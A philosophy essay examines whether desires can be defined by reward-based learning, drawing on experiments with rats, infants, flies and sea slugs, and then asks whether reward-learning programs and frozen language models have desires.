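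The full rats probably did not do the same with the lever because it was further removed from the food. The rod came immediately before the salt, whereas a rat that had pressed the lever still had to walk to the food cup, push open a flap and eat. Balleine noticed that rats that had trained hungry and were now full pressed the lever a great deal but seldom opened the flap, while those that had trained full and were now hungry did the reverse. Specific predictions about the body seem to fade quickly as the outcome gets further away, while a general sense that something is worthwhile persists. Many people have gone to the fridge because it seemed like a good idea, then lost interest when they saw the food.

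### Wanting bodily balance

These results bear on Schroeder's claim that hunger, which comes and goes, serves a lasting intrinsic desire for bodily balance. The claim is attractive because one unchanging rule can make the same food attractive or repellent depending on the body's state, without a separate, temporary desire. Suppose the reward of a mouthful is the amount by which it brings the body closer to its set point. If the set point for salt is 10 units and a mouthful adds 3, a rat that already has 10 ends up 3 units away, so the mouthful has a reward of −3. A rat that has only 5 goes from 5 units away to 2, so the same mouthful has a reward of +3.

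Katz objects that a hungry child surely wants the roll itself. He accepts that the states Schroeder describes may have the biological function of meeting the body's needs, but he criticizes Schroeder for drawing conclusions about what the child wants from an account of what parts of the child do.

The experiments support Katz. An instrumental desire requires a belief that one thing is a means to another, but the salt rats had never been short of salt, so they could not have learned that it cures the deficiency. Any such belief would have to be innate, and it would then be unclear how it differs from an innate rule that makes salt rewarding to a body that lacks it. Balleine's rats are also difficult for Schroeder to explain. They worked for food that their bodies did not need, and stopped within a few trials of eating it. Food takes some time to change the blood, so they probably stopped because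 it no longer tasted so good.

Even without appealing to set points, Schroeder could keep his view that intrinsic desires last. Perhaps the child has a standing desire to eat *when hungry*, which the child would recognize. This desire is there all day, but it makes no difference after lunch because eating without hunger would not satisfy it.

The two proposals differ on whether someone has a reason to skip lunch before a feast. Suppose her blood sugar falls by 5 units. On the set-point rule, she loses 5 in the afternoon and gains 5 at dinner, for a total of 0, so she has no reason to go hungry. If her desire is instead to eat when hungry, she does have a reason, because hunger lets her satisfy that desire more fully. People do skip lunch before a feast, which favours the second proposal. Schroeder might reply that they do it for the pleasure, which his theory separates from desire. But then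 he would need to explain why food gives more pleasure after a fast than the set-point rule can account for, given that the fast itself was unpleasant.

### What plays the part of reward in people

These disputes reflect a more general question about which things in a human being correspond to the rewards of learning theory. De Font-Reaulx points out that, in the theory, reward must be both a signal simple enough to drive learning and the thing the agent is ultimately trying to get. In a computer program, one number fills both roles. In people, the simple signals come from things like sugar and injury, but the things people try hardest to achieve are often very complicated.

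De Font-Reaulx compares three views of reward. Nativism identifies reward with innate signals, triggered by things such as rich food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else has only value, meaning that it leads people to expect those signals. The goal-based view, which he attributes to Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield's 2019 paper *Where does value come from?*, among others, identifies reward with achieving goals that a person has acquired, such as doing the right thing or seeing one's children flourish. His own view, evidentialism, holds that innate signals are evidence about a further quantity he calls basic value, and that people are trying to get basic value, not the signals.

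He compares this to judging distance by sight. Light on the retina helps a person estimate the distance of a tree, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, the sweetness of a doughnut is evidence that doughnuts are worth eating, and there can be other evidence. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, without ever having had a bad experience with one.

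### Where goals come from

De Font-Reaulx's main objection to the goal-based view is that it leads to a regress. Suppose a mathematician wants above all to prove the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes). She was not born with this goal, so she must have acquired it, presumably by learning. But learning needs a standard for ranking results, and on the goal-based view ultimate goals provide that standard. If the standard came from a goal she acquired earlier, the same question arises about how she acquired that one.

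The objection works only if every goal is acquired. Rigoli's account of conditioned reinforcement starts from innate rewards, and the regress stops there. Imitation might also avoid it. A child who picks up an interest in plastic discs from her friends need not have judged discs to be better, by any standard, than something else. A view on which some rewards are innate and others learned therefore escapes the regress, and it is close to Schroeder's own. It does not answer de Font-Reaulx's other objection, that calories and a proof seem too different to do the same job in learning. Sugar on the tongue can produce a reward signal at once, but it may take months to establish that a proof is correct. This matters less if reward depends on representations, because the mathematician can get her signal when she comes to believe she has a proof.

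Evidentialism faces a regress of its own. To treat sweetness as evidence of basic value, a mind must already have some idea of how the two are related. A person can check a visual estimate of a tree's distance by walking to the tree, but there is no comparable way to check a signal such as sweetness against basic value. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning will reach the right values if the signal matches basic value on average, but will fail if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sugar tastes good but health is what matters. He does not explain how a learner could tell which case it is in. Evolution may have fixed the connection in advance, but then evidentialism relies on innate facts, as nativism does.

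He defines basic value by its role, as whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size. In one of his examples, Kurt optimizes for holiness, and we can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy. This is a good reply to the charge that evidentialism requires objective values, but it weakens the comparison with sight, since there is always some distance to the tree.

### Love and science

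According to nativism, people pursue love and science only because they expect primary rewards from them. De Font-Reaulx finds this as hard to believe as the claim that everyone acts only for pleasure.

Nativists can add to the list of innate rewards. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat things as valuable for the purpose of learning, and he counts some social interactions among those things. He also cites the proposal that making progress in learning is itself rewarding. Rigoli finds good evidence that very young children seek company and are curious even when they gain nothing else from it, though he is less sure that curiosity is innate in the relevant sense. If such rewards are innate, a life rich in reward would include friends and discoveries as well as food.

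But these rewards are too general. If Marta's only innate reward here were good company, a livelier woman who lived closer would suit her better than her sister. A biologist who found only learning progress rewarding would happily give up her bees for any subject that taught her as much. Butlin himself lists specific friendships among the things people must *learn* to value. The goal-based view handles this well, since Marta's goal can simply be to be with her sister. Evidentialism also allows Marta to represent time with her sister as having basic value. But de Font-Reaulx adds that, on his view, nothing has terminal or instrumental value in an absolute sense, because all motivations aim to track basic value. This gives up the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental desire that the reward theory started from.

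Byrnes offers a way to keep an innate reward function without reducing love to it. The agent he describes cannot see its reward function, only the rewards it delivers. From experience it learns a model of the world and estimates how good the things in that model are. Byrnes identifies desires with these learned valuations. If the agent assigns 10 points to something and gets −5 when it happens, the learning process lowers the valuation, but until then the agent wants the thing itself. On this account, Marta came to value her sister because her sister was on her mind when many good things happened, but she does not use that valuation to predict hugs and breakfasts.

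Byrnes uses "desire" broadly, for whatever makes an agent choose one option over another, including an urge for another cigarette. His view is closer to Pober's than to Schroeder's, because a valuation is a kind of expectation. For Schroeder, if the reward function contains only innate rewards, then Marta does not intrinsically desire to be with her sister, and Khan does not intrinsically desire abolition. They value these things only because of what those things have led to. Schroeder therefore needs learned rewards more than Byrnes or Pober does, and the evidence for them is weaker than he would like.

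### An agent that stimulates its own reward signal

If reward is a signal in the brain, the best possible life might be one spent pressing a button that produces it. Researchers call this wireheading. De Font-Reaulx argues that nativism makes such a life rational, but that people see its milder forms, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can resist them when they stop to think. Butlin mentions a similar worry about the computer scientist Andrew Barto's idea that the learning agent is only part of the person and receives reward signals from outside itself. An electrode could then give this inner agent everything it seeks.

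A nativist can reply that the reward is the food, not the signal that food causes. Schroeder's definition makes this distinction, so an electrode that produces the signal directly does not satisfy any desire. A perfect simulation of her sister would not satisfy Marta's desire either, though she would think it had. On the goal-based view, too, pressing a button does not satisfy a desire to prove the Goldbach conjecture, because it does not prove the conjecture.

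In de Font-Reaulx's theory, the button produces misleading evidence, which a person can discount once she knows where it comes from. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some activity has a basic value of 1, and otherwise it has none. A pleasant signal has a probability of 0.8 if the activity is valuable and 0.2 if it is not. After one pleasant signal, the probability that it is valuable is

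(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If an electrode would have produced the signal in either case, both probabilities are 1, and the result is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5. She has learned nothing about the activity, so she has no reason to seek the signal. This reasoning is sound, but people do not always act on it. The patients who pressed a button to stimulate their own brains knew where the effect came from, yet they pressed it almost continually.

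Byrnes's account explains this better. He distinguishes a weak drive to get more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, in which reward is all an agent cares about. He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive but hardly anyone has the strong one, and he attributes this to the order in which people learn. A child discovers early that eating sweets leads to reward. Once she predicts this reward correctly, the prediction error is zero. If she learns years later that a certain signal in her brain predicts the same reward just as well, no error is left to give the signal value. This is the blocking effect again, and it keeps people from wanting the signal merely because they have read about it.

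It does not protect someone who has already pressed the button. The first press brings a large, unpredicted reward, so the prediction error is positive, and whatever she was thinking about at the time, including the button, becomes more desirable. She now has a desire to press it in Byrnes's sense, and probably in Pober's. Schroeder would have to say that she has an urge without a desire, as he and Arpaly say of the addict.

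Learned valuations have the opposite weakness, because they can fade when rewards shrink. Byrnes writes that he would not mind if his taste in ice cream changed, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children, and his account allows that to happen. Suppose a man's visits to his mother had a value of 1, but she no longer recognizes him and each visit now brings a reward of only 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3. Yet some people visit for years without caring any less. Being near one's mother may still be innately rewarding, or her comfort may have become a learned reward, so that seeing her warm and fed adds to the reward of a visit whatever she can give in return.

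## Whether infants and animals have desires

Schroeder's definition allows infants and animals to have desires. To desire that P, a creature must have a lasting capacity to perceive or think that P, and representing P must contribute directly to the signal by which it learns from rewards. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people share the reward system in Arpaly and Schroeder's theory with many other animals. Pober writes that mammals in general have this system in the midbrain dopamine circuit.

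A creature can meet these conditions without language or a concept of desire. In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997), an adult showed delight at eating raw broccoli and disgust at eating crackers, then held out her hand for more food. Children aged 18 months tended to give her broccoli, but 14-month-olds gave her the crackers they themselves liked. The younger children wanted crackers but seem not to have understood that someone else might not. A creature doesn't need self-awareness either, because its desire for milk involves a signal that depends on a representation of milk, not of itself as wanting milk. If the immobile Weather Watchers can have desires, a newborn can want things it has no way of getting.

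Schroeder counts the hypothalamus's tracking of blood sugar as a representation, so on his theory even a newborn has a desire about its blood sugar, as long as that tracking already feeds a learning signal. That would be enough to show that infants have desires, but a more interesting question is whether they want anything in the world around them, such as a voice or a toy.

Some other theories set much stricter conditions for having desires. Thomas Scanlon (1998) holds that in the most familiar cases of desire, a person's attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of something. Donald Davidson (1982) argued that a creature needs language to have beliefs, and beliefs to have desires. On views like these it is hard to say that a crying baby wants milk, which most people would consider a serious problem.

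A theory can link desire to value without denying that infants and animals have desires. Carruthers thinks that valence represents things as good or bad without using any concept of goodness. He attributes it to all organisms that can learn what is good or bad for them, including snails and many insects. A theory of desire built on valence could therefore attribute desires to as many animals as Schroeder's does. The review of *In Praise of Desire* suggests that some desires come from the reward system and that others, which evolved later, come from judgements about what would be best, in which case a rat might have only the first kind.

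### Sucking to hear a voice

In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten newborns, all less than three days old, a teat connected to recording equipment. The Artful Parent's *Newborns who calm at their mother's voice* explains that the length of the pauses between bursts of sucking determined which of two recordings a baby heard. One was of the baby's mother reading a Dr Seuss story, and the other was of another woman. Eight of the ten babies shifted their pauses toward the length that produced their mother's voice. Some had to lengthen their pauses and others had to shorten them, so general excitement cannot explain the result.

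The babies had spent at most 12 hours with their mothers since birth, which suggests they had learned the voice in the womb. *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen* (Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl, 2015) reviews the later experiments. Newborns preferred a recording of their mother's voice with the high frequencies filtered out, as they are in the womb, over an ordinary recording. They did not prefer their father's voice to a strange man's, although they could tell the two apart. When mothers had read a nursery rhyme aloud during pregnancy, their babies later sucked more to hear that rhyme than a new one, whether or not their mother was reading it.

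This is good evidence that certain sounds are rewards for newborns, since the babies learned to do whatever produced them. It is much weaker evidence that a newborn wants its mother. The rhyme was rewarding even in a stranger's voice, so the babies may have found familiar sounds rewarding. To want its mother, a baby would have to represent the voice as belonging to someone, or at least connect it with her smell and touch. The sucking experiments do not test whether newborns do either.

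Moon and colleagues' own experiment suggests that one of the two conditions for desire can be met without the other. Earlier recordings had shown that sleeping newborns' brains respond differently to the word "baby" depending on whether their mother or a stranger says it. Moon and colleagues played the same word to 36 babies who were awake and on average about a day old. For ten minutes, sucking triggered a recording of the mother in one minute and of a stranger in the next. The babies sucked 28.7 times a minute for their mother and 27.0 times for the stranger, a difference well within chance. They also sucked no more overall than another 24 babies who heard only strangers.

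If these babies recognized the voice, as the earlier brain recordings suggest, they had a representation that contributed little or nothing to their learning. On Schroeder's theory, they could perceive their mother saying "baby" without wanting to hear it. But the recordings came from different babies, and sucking is a noisy measure. Moon and colleagues also had to exclude 29 babies, mostly for drowsiness, so they could have missed a weak preference.

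### Kicking to move a mobile

According to *Remembering New Words*, a task devised by the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier works with infants as young as two months. The baby lies on its back with a ribbon tied to one ankle. *Making the World Behave* describes the usual procedure. For the first three minutes, the other end of the ribbon is tied to an empty stand, and the experimenter counts the baby's kicks. For the next nine minutes, it is tied to a mobile, which moves more when the baby kicks more. For the last three minutes, it is tied to the empty stand again.

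Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026), in *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, tested whether 26 three-month-olds in Tajikistan would learn to kick more with a leg attached to a mobile. Families there keep infants of this age in a gahvora, a cradle that binds their limbs and body, for 18 to 22 hours a day. Only 14 of the 26 met the usual criterion for learning, which is to kick at least one and a half times as often at the end of training as before it, though Karasik and colleagues conclude that all the infants learned. In North American samples, 80 to 90 per cent of three-month-olds learn within a session. The group results are more convincing, because the infants came to kick more with the attached leg than with the free one, which they would not have done if they had only been warming up after a day in the cradle.

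The infants also cried much more when kicking stopped working. They could have been disappointed, which would mean they had expected a reward, as Pober's theory requires for desire. They may also have been tired of being on the floor after fifteen minutes. Karasik and colleagues point out that the crying rose sharply in the last three minutes rather than gradually, but acknowledge that they would need a comparison group without a working mobile to settle the question.

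Other experiments make this sign of expectation look less reliable. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* describes infants of five to six months who heard and saw an imitation whenever they made a sound. They vocalized more and more while the imitation continued. The experimenters expected a burst of further attempts when it stopped, as if the infants were testing what had gone wrong, but the result was too weak to confirm statistically. Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, note that even the mobile task seems to work less reliably in laboratories than in homes.

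It is also unclear whether the kicking baby wants the mobile to move or wants to *make* it move. John Watson and Craig Ramey (1972) gave eight-week-olds a mobile that turned when they pressed their heads on a pillow. These babies soon began to smile and coo at it, more than babies whose mobile turned by itself. This suggests that control was part of the reward. If so, the content of the baby's desire is more complicated than it first seems, because the baby must represent a connection between its own movement and the mobile's. One could test this by letting a baby that has learned to move the mobile by kicking watch it move by itself. If the baby keeps kicking, it probably wants to be the one moving the mobile.

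### What brain scans add

Neither kind of experiment measures the learning signal directly. As of 2026, no one had made recordings in infants comparable to those from Schultz's monkeys, but two lines of research come closer to testing the theory's conditions.

Some of the evidence concerns whether infants can represent the things they might want. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Rhodri Cusack of Trinity College Dublin described scans of 112 two-month-olds and 52 nine-month-olds who were awake and looking at pictures. ReachMD's *fMRI and AI Show Category-Specific Infant Brain Responses at 2 Months* (2026) reports that in 130 infants, a region of the visual brain responded with different patterns to 12 categories of things. So a two-month-old can already tell apart many kinds of things it might want. The scans don't show whether any of these representations affected a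 learning signal.

Hare, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Tegmental Area Functional Connectivity*, scanned the reward systems of 94 sleeping one-month-olds. Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose and fell with activity in the midbrain area that supplies much of its dopamine. Infants with a stronger link between the two areas enjoyed boisterous play less at six months, according to their caregivers. If a stronger link simply meant stronger rewards, we would expect them to enjoy it more. Hare and colleagues say that the connection's function in infancy is unknown and warn against assuming that it is the same as in adults.

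They also cite an experiment on infant rats in which switching certain dopamine connections on or off changed how much the pups approached their caregiver. But those connections ran to the amygdala, and approaching a caregiver is not the same as learning from her. *Reward processing differences in autism* confirms that researchers know little about how reward processing develops in typical infants. Measurements in older children are easier to interpret. For instance, *Reward positivity and affective functioning in early childhood* reports that in children aged four to seven, the brain's electrical response to rewards varied with how much positive emotion the children showed.

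The best evidence so far that newborns have desires in Schroeder's sense is that they learn to suck in a particular way to hear a particular sound. Some process must be strengthening that pattern of sucking, even if nobody has recorded the process itself.

### Rats that remember which food they worked for

Rats also learn to do what brings rewards, and experimenters can test more thoroughly whether rats have a particular outcome in mind. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) gave rats two kinds of food pellet, one that they had to press a lever to get and one that came free. Adams and Dickinson then made some rats sick after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others sick after eating the free ones. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

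The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they once earned by pressing the lever now pressed it less than the other rats did. Both groups had been equally sick, so sickness alone could not have caused the difference. A stored value for the lever could not have caused it either, because nothing that happened away from the lever would have changed that value in either group. The rats must have remembered that the lever produced that particular food.

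This is stronger evidence of representation than anything from the infants, because the rats responded to facts about absent food. It also fits Pober's theory, in which desire involves expecting a reward. Schroeder's theory requires only that a rat represent the food when it comes. Adams found in 1982 that rats that had earned many more pellets kept pressing the lever even after he had spoiled the food. Their pressing had become a habit, but this does not show that they had never wanted the pellets or that they had stopped wanting food.

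A rat's desires may not depend on dopamine either. The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* mentions animals engineered to have no working dopamine system, which starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine. He suggests that animals may need dopamine to act on their desires even if some of those desires reside elsewhere. Siobhan Robinson and colleagues (2005) gave caffeine to such mice and trained them to find food in a maze. When the experimenters later restored dopamine, the mice's choices showed that they had already learned where the food was. If they learned this from rewards, they must have had a learning signal other than dopamine, and Schroeder could say that their desires were connected to that signal.

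### Reward and punishment in a fly

Fruit flies are far more distant relatives, but researchers understand how they learn in great detail. A fly that smells an odour and then gets sugar will later go towards the odour, while one that gets an electric shock instead will avoid it. Different dopamine neurons respond to sugar and to shock, and experimenters can produce either kind of memory by activating the right neurons without any sugar or shock.

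The learning takes place in a structure called the mushroom body, where a smell activates a small set of cells. These connect to some output neurons that promote approach and others that promote avoidance. Suppose a new smell drives both with strength 1, so the fly's inclination to approach is 1 − 1 = 0. Sugar activates the reward neurons, which weaken the smell's connection to the avoidance neurons, say to 0.6. The inclination is now 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. A shock instead weakens the connection to the approach neurons, giving 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

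In this circuit, reward makes the fly approach by *weakening* a connection. Schroeder's theory can allow this because it depends on the kind of learning, not on whether each synapse gets stronger. The fly's separate neurons for reward and punishment are also a clear case of the parallel systems in which Arpaly and Schroeder place desires and aversions.

The division is less tidy when an expected shock does not come. Johannes Felsenberg and colleagues (2018) found that a fly then forms a second memory, through reward neurons, alongside its memory of the shock. In effect, the fly learns from relief as it would from a reward. If it represents the absence of the shock, it might count as both desiring that absence and being averse to the shock. A simpler possibility is that the failed prediction triggers the reward neurons without the fly representing an absence.

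Michael Schleyer and colleagues (2015) tested whether fly larvae, which have about 10,000 neurons, represent what they have been rewarded with or store only a value. They paired an odour with either fructose or an amino acid, both of which larvae like. Larvae trained with fructose went towards the odour when the surface beneath them contained the amino acid, but not when it contained fructose. Larvae trained with the amino acid went towards the odour when the surface contained fructose, but not when it contained the amino acid. If the larvae had remembered only that the odour meant something good, both foods should have had the same effect.

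This looks a little like wanting fructose until one has it. It is slightly less convincing than the rats' behaviour, because the taste of fructose might switch off a memory that fructose produced, without the larva thinking of fructose in advance. Still, the memory differs with the food, and the larva uses it to decide whether to search. Unless perception requires much more than this, flies meet both of Schroeder's conditions for at least a few foods.

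If desire is a natural kind, it might matter that a fly's brain has evolved separately from ours for over 500 million years. Both flies and people use dopamine for learning, but flies do so in the mushroom body and people in the striatum. Since Schroeder allows that a system made of inorganic parts could have desires, the fly's anatomy gives him no reason to exclude it.

### A sea slug and a cell in a dish

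The sea slug *Aplysia* is a harder case. When it swallows seaweed, a nerve from its gullet sends signals to the neurons that control feeding. Björn Brembs and colleagues (2002) used an electrode to stimulate this nerve whenever a slug happened to make a biting movement, with no food present. Other slugs got the same stimulation regardless of what they were doing. The first group bit more often afterwards than the second, even the next day.

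The experimenters then took a single neuron that helps to produce these bites and grew it in a dish. If a puff of dopamine came immediately after strong activity, the neuron became easier to activate. So even an isolated cell can do more of what came before a reward signal. The cell doesn't want dopamine, and Schroeder's theory explains why. It changes in response to a reward signal, but it has no representation of an outcome that could contribute to such a signal.

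The whole slug's learning certainly depends on something like a reward signal, which food normally sets off. On Schroeder's theory, the slug desires food if the activity in the nerve counts as perceiving food. Schroeder says (2004, p. 65) that representational systems characteristically "have the capacity to misrepresent the world". One could say that the electrode made the slug misrepresent its gullet as full of seaweed, and that it learned accordingly, just as Juan learns when he mistakes a grimace for a smile. But one could equally say that the electrode stimulated a nerve that food usually stimulates, and that the slug represented nothing.

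A stricter account of perception would favour the second description. Tyler Burge (2010) holds that a creature perceives a thing only if it can track some feature of the thing while its own sensory stimulation changes, as when a person sees that a plate is round from any angle. Nothing in the nerve's response to food suggests this ability. But applying the test to every sense might also exclude a newborn's taste of sugar, and sugar is one of the most obvious candidates for something a newborn wants.

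It may be more useful to require that the representation do something besides trigger the learning signal. The rats used their memory of a pellet to decide whether to press, and the larvae compared a remembered food with the food they were on. In Brembs's experiment, the nerve signal made the slug bite more often, but the experiment didn't show that the slug connected biting with food. One could test this by training a slug to bite for real food, making that food unpleasant in another tank, and seeing whether the slug then bit less. If it did, that would be good evidence that it had wanted the food. A slug that kept biting as often might be like Adams's overtrained rats, so the result would count against desire only if nothing else suggested that the slug could represent food.

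Slugs are no easier to classify under Pober's theory. They can learn that a touch on the lips comes before food, and then bite when they feel the touch. If the touch has become a predictive cue for food, the slug has the sort of arrangement that Pober identifies with desire, but if it has only become another trigger for biting, there is no expectation of reward. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so we would have to look for a separate estimate of reward in the slug's nervous system. I don't expect to find an agreed boundary, because simple detectors can become representations by small steps.

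### What exactly the rat wants

Even when an animal plainly wants something, it can be hard to say what. Stephen Stich (1979) illustrated the problem with the example of a dog that seems to believe there is a meaty bone in the yard. The dog doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons, and it might be just as pleased with a plastic bone that smelled right. If none of our sentences expresses what the dog is thinking, a sceptic may conclude that there is no fact about what it believes or wants.

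It is also unclear what the monkeys in Schultz's experiments wanted. Pober notes that their dopamine neurons responded when the monkeys received the juice, before they drank it, and infers that getting the juice was already a cue for drinking it. If so, the monkeys might have wanted to drink, to taste something sweet, or to get whatever effect the juice had on their blood. Katz's objection about the hungry child and the roll also applies to the monkeys, although the child, unlike them, will soon be able to say what it wants.

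Experimenters can narrow the options by separating sweetness from calories, which normally come together. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found in 1950 that hungry rats would learn to get saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found in 2008 that mice unable to taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water to plain water, and that the sugar raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. So both sweetness and nourishment seem to contribute to reward, and neither is merely a cue for the other.

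Christopher Burke and Scott Waddell (2011) found the same combination in flies. Flies remembered an odour less well if it had come with a sweet sugar they could not digest, but adding a tasteless, nourishing substance improved the memory. A fly, like a rat, may therefore have two desires where we would casually speak of one desire for sugar.

This gives us an answer to Stich, because we can describe an animal's desire by finding out which substitutes contribute as much to its learning and which don't. The description will be clumsy, and words like "food" or "bone" will only approximate it, but an approximate description can still describe something definite. The spoiling experiments show that a rat distinguishes one kind of pellet from another, whatever words we use for them.

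Testing an animal with substitutes shows which things it treats alike, but not which of them would satisfy it and which would only fool it. A rat that drinks saccharin may want sweetness and get it, or it may want sugar and be deceived, and it learns the same thing either way.

Saying more requires a theory of how representations get their content, and Schroeder does not commit to one. If a representation is about whatever it evolved to detect, the taste of sweetness may be about sugar, and the rat mistakes saccharin for sugar. Carruthers would probably agree, since he thinks valence represents adaptive value and saccharin has little. If a representation is about whatever regularly causes it, sweet things in general will satisfy the rat. The second answer seems more natural for an animal that keeps drinking saccharin day after day, but the learning signal alone is no reason to prefer it.

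## Whether artificial reward learners have desires

The sea slug is hard to classify because nobody knows exactly what its nerve represents. With a computer program, anyone who has the code can find out where the reward comes from and what it changes. Schroeder's definition does not require a biological brain, so it should apply to programs that learn from reward. Whether such a program has desires under it depends on how the program is designed.

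| Design | Example | What produces the reward | Is there a learning signal in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from outside | A program that learns a video game from its score | The game | Only while the program is still learning |
| Reward from the learner's own representations | A robot that rewards itself for seeing a cup on a shelf | The robot's recognition system | Only while the robot is still learning |
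| Frozen language model | A chatbot whose connections no longer change | A separate scoring program, during training | Normally not |
| Language model with written goals | A character in a simulated town | Nothing | Normally not |

### A score from outside

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes DQN, a program that played Atari video games at a human level. Its inputs are the pixels on the screen, its actions are the moves a player could make, and its reward is the change in the score. After each move, it uses a prediction error to correct its estimate of how much reward the move will lead to.

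Suppose that DQN scores a point whenever it hits a ball. Its network probably represents where the ball is, but the game awards the point regardless of what the network represents. If DQN hit the ball but a fault in the picture made it look like a miss, the score would still rise by 1. Juan, by contrast, learns from a grimace as he would from a smile if he mistakes it for one. DQN's representation of a hit does not contribute to its reward, so on the strict reading of the original theory, DQN does not desire to hit the ball.

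The representation contributes to *expected* reward. If the next screen has an estimated value of 0.8 and γ is 0.9, it adds 0.72 to the error. This makes DQN a better candidate on Pober's revised theory, which defines desire by what the reward system expects to be rewarding. But DQN gives each move a single number for all the points it may bring, without indicating what the points will be for. DQN may therefore not expect any particular outcome to be rewarding, unlike the rats that remembered which food their lever brought.

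### Tan's pole balancer

Tan argues that reward learners can have desires, using the example of a program that balances a pole hinged to a cart. The program's actor pushes the cart forwards or backwards, and its critic estimates how much reward each push will bring. Suppose the critic estimates 0.6 for a forward push and the reward is 1. The error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises by half the error, to 0.8, and the actor becomes more likely to push forwards the next time the pole leans the same way.

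Tan uses Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory of representation to show that the program's numbers represent something. The theory has three requirements. First, the system must reach the same result in varied conditions. The trained program can right the pole whichever way it leans, whereas a program that always pushed forwards could not. Second, a process such as natural selection or learning must have stabilized the result, so that it is not an accident. Third, states inside the system must correlate with conditions that matter to the task, and the system must make use of that correlation. The prediction error meets the third requirement because it improves the critic's estimates only to the extent that it matches the gap between the reward and the estimate.

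Tan then claims that the program represents the reward received, r, *as a reward*, because of where r appears in the subtraction. If the formula were V − r, the error in the example would be −0.4 and the estimate would fall to 0.4, then to 0.1 after another such push. The program would learn to avoid whatever went better than expected, whereas with the actual formula it learns to seek high values of r.

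This argument shows that r *functions* as a reward, but not that the program represents it as one. Tan does not need to show that, since Juan need not represent a smile as a reward either. But Tan's argument lacks a counterpart to the smile, which would be an outcome that the program represents and could therefore want. If r represents only an amount of reward, then reward is all the program could desire.

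Shea's requirements suggest a better answer. In the usual version of the task, r is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. The program learns to balance the pole only because of this correlation, so r arguably represents the pole as being up. If a fault delivered a 1 after the pole had fallen, r would misrepresent the pole as being up, and the program would still learn from that reward, as Juan learns from the grimace. On this reading, the program desires that the pole stay up.

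However, r only feeds the learning signal. The program uses other numbers, such as the pole's angle, to determine which way to push, and changing its record of the angle would not change r. In Juan, the capacity to recognize that his partner is smiling also contributes to his reward. The pole balancer is more like the slug, whose nerve triggers learning but may not represent food. Since Schroeder counts the body's tracking of blood sugar as representation, he would find it hard to exclude either the slug or the pole balancer.

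### A reward the learner works out for itself

An engineer can avoid this difficulty by making the reward depend on what the learner perceives. A robot might have a system that recognizes when a cup is on a shelf. The robot uses this system to guide its arm, and also gets a reward of 1 whenever the system registers the cup there. If someone props up a photograph of a cup on a shelf, the robot gets the reward and learns from it. As long as it goes on learning, the robot meets Schroeder's definition about as well as a rat does, and intrinsically desires that the cup be on the shelf.

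Counting the game as part of DQN would make its reward internal, like the robot's, but would not give DQN the right kind of representation. One could object that the two differ only in where we draw the boundary of the learner, and that dopamine neurons also get their information from elsewhere in the brain. But the robot's recognition system can misrepresent the cup, while the game's registering of a hit leaves no room for that kind of error, because the hit is itself an event in the game's code.

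Sripada (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes a reward object, which is in the world, from the reward signals it causes in the head. His example is a football fan who enjoys athletic displays and the company of his father and friends, and so becomes attached to the Detroit Lions. The team itself then causes reward signals. The robot's reward object is the cup on the shelf, and the robot cannot become attached to anything else. Its desires are therefore few and rigid, which Schroeder's definition allows.

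### The frozen language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often train it further with reward. A person or a scoring program rates its replies, and an algorithm adjusts its connections to make highly rated replies more likely. Developers usually stop adjusting the connections before they release the model. After that, a user's thanks or correction may affect the model's next reply but does not change its connections.

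On the original theory, the released model has no desires, because nothing it represents would contribute to a learning signal. It differs in this way from Juan asleep, whose representations would still contribute to one, and from his teacher, whose brain still computes the signal when she has nothing left to learn.

A frozen program would be more like the teacher if its developers had only set its learning rate to 0. It might still compute an error of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, but the resulting change would be 0 × 0.4 = 0. Schroeder could say that this signal is like the teacher's, or that it is not a learning signal because it cannot change anything. This question doesn't arise for most released language models, because they no longer receive any reward from which to compute an error.

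The revised theory can have a different implication, because a system can still expect reward after it stops learning. Suppose developers stop training a medical chatbot but keep its critic, the part that estimates reward. The critic assigns 0.9 to replies that give the correct dose of a medicine and 0.2 to evasive ones, and the chatbot uses these estimates to choose its replies. Pober's theory would seem to imply that the chatbot wants to give the correct dose, even though it will never receive a reward. If the developers keep only the part that generates text, the chatbot may still tend to give the correct dose without estimating any reward, which is more like a habit. Pober could also deny that a critic is still part of a reward system once its estimates can no longer be corrected.

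A human case favours the revised theory. Suppose an illness permanently stops a father's brain from producing learning signals but leaves his expectations and feelings intact. He still looks forward to seeing his daughter and sets off to meet her. Surely he did not stop wanting to see her the moment he fell ill, but the original theory implies that he did. The original theory had the same problem with the Weather Watchers whose connections were fixed.

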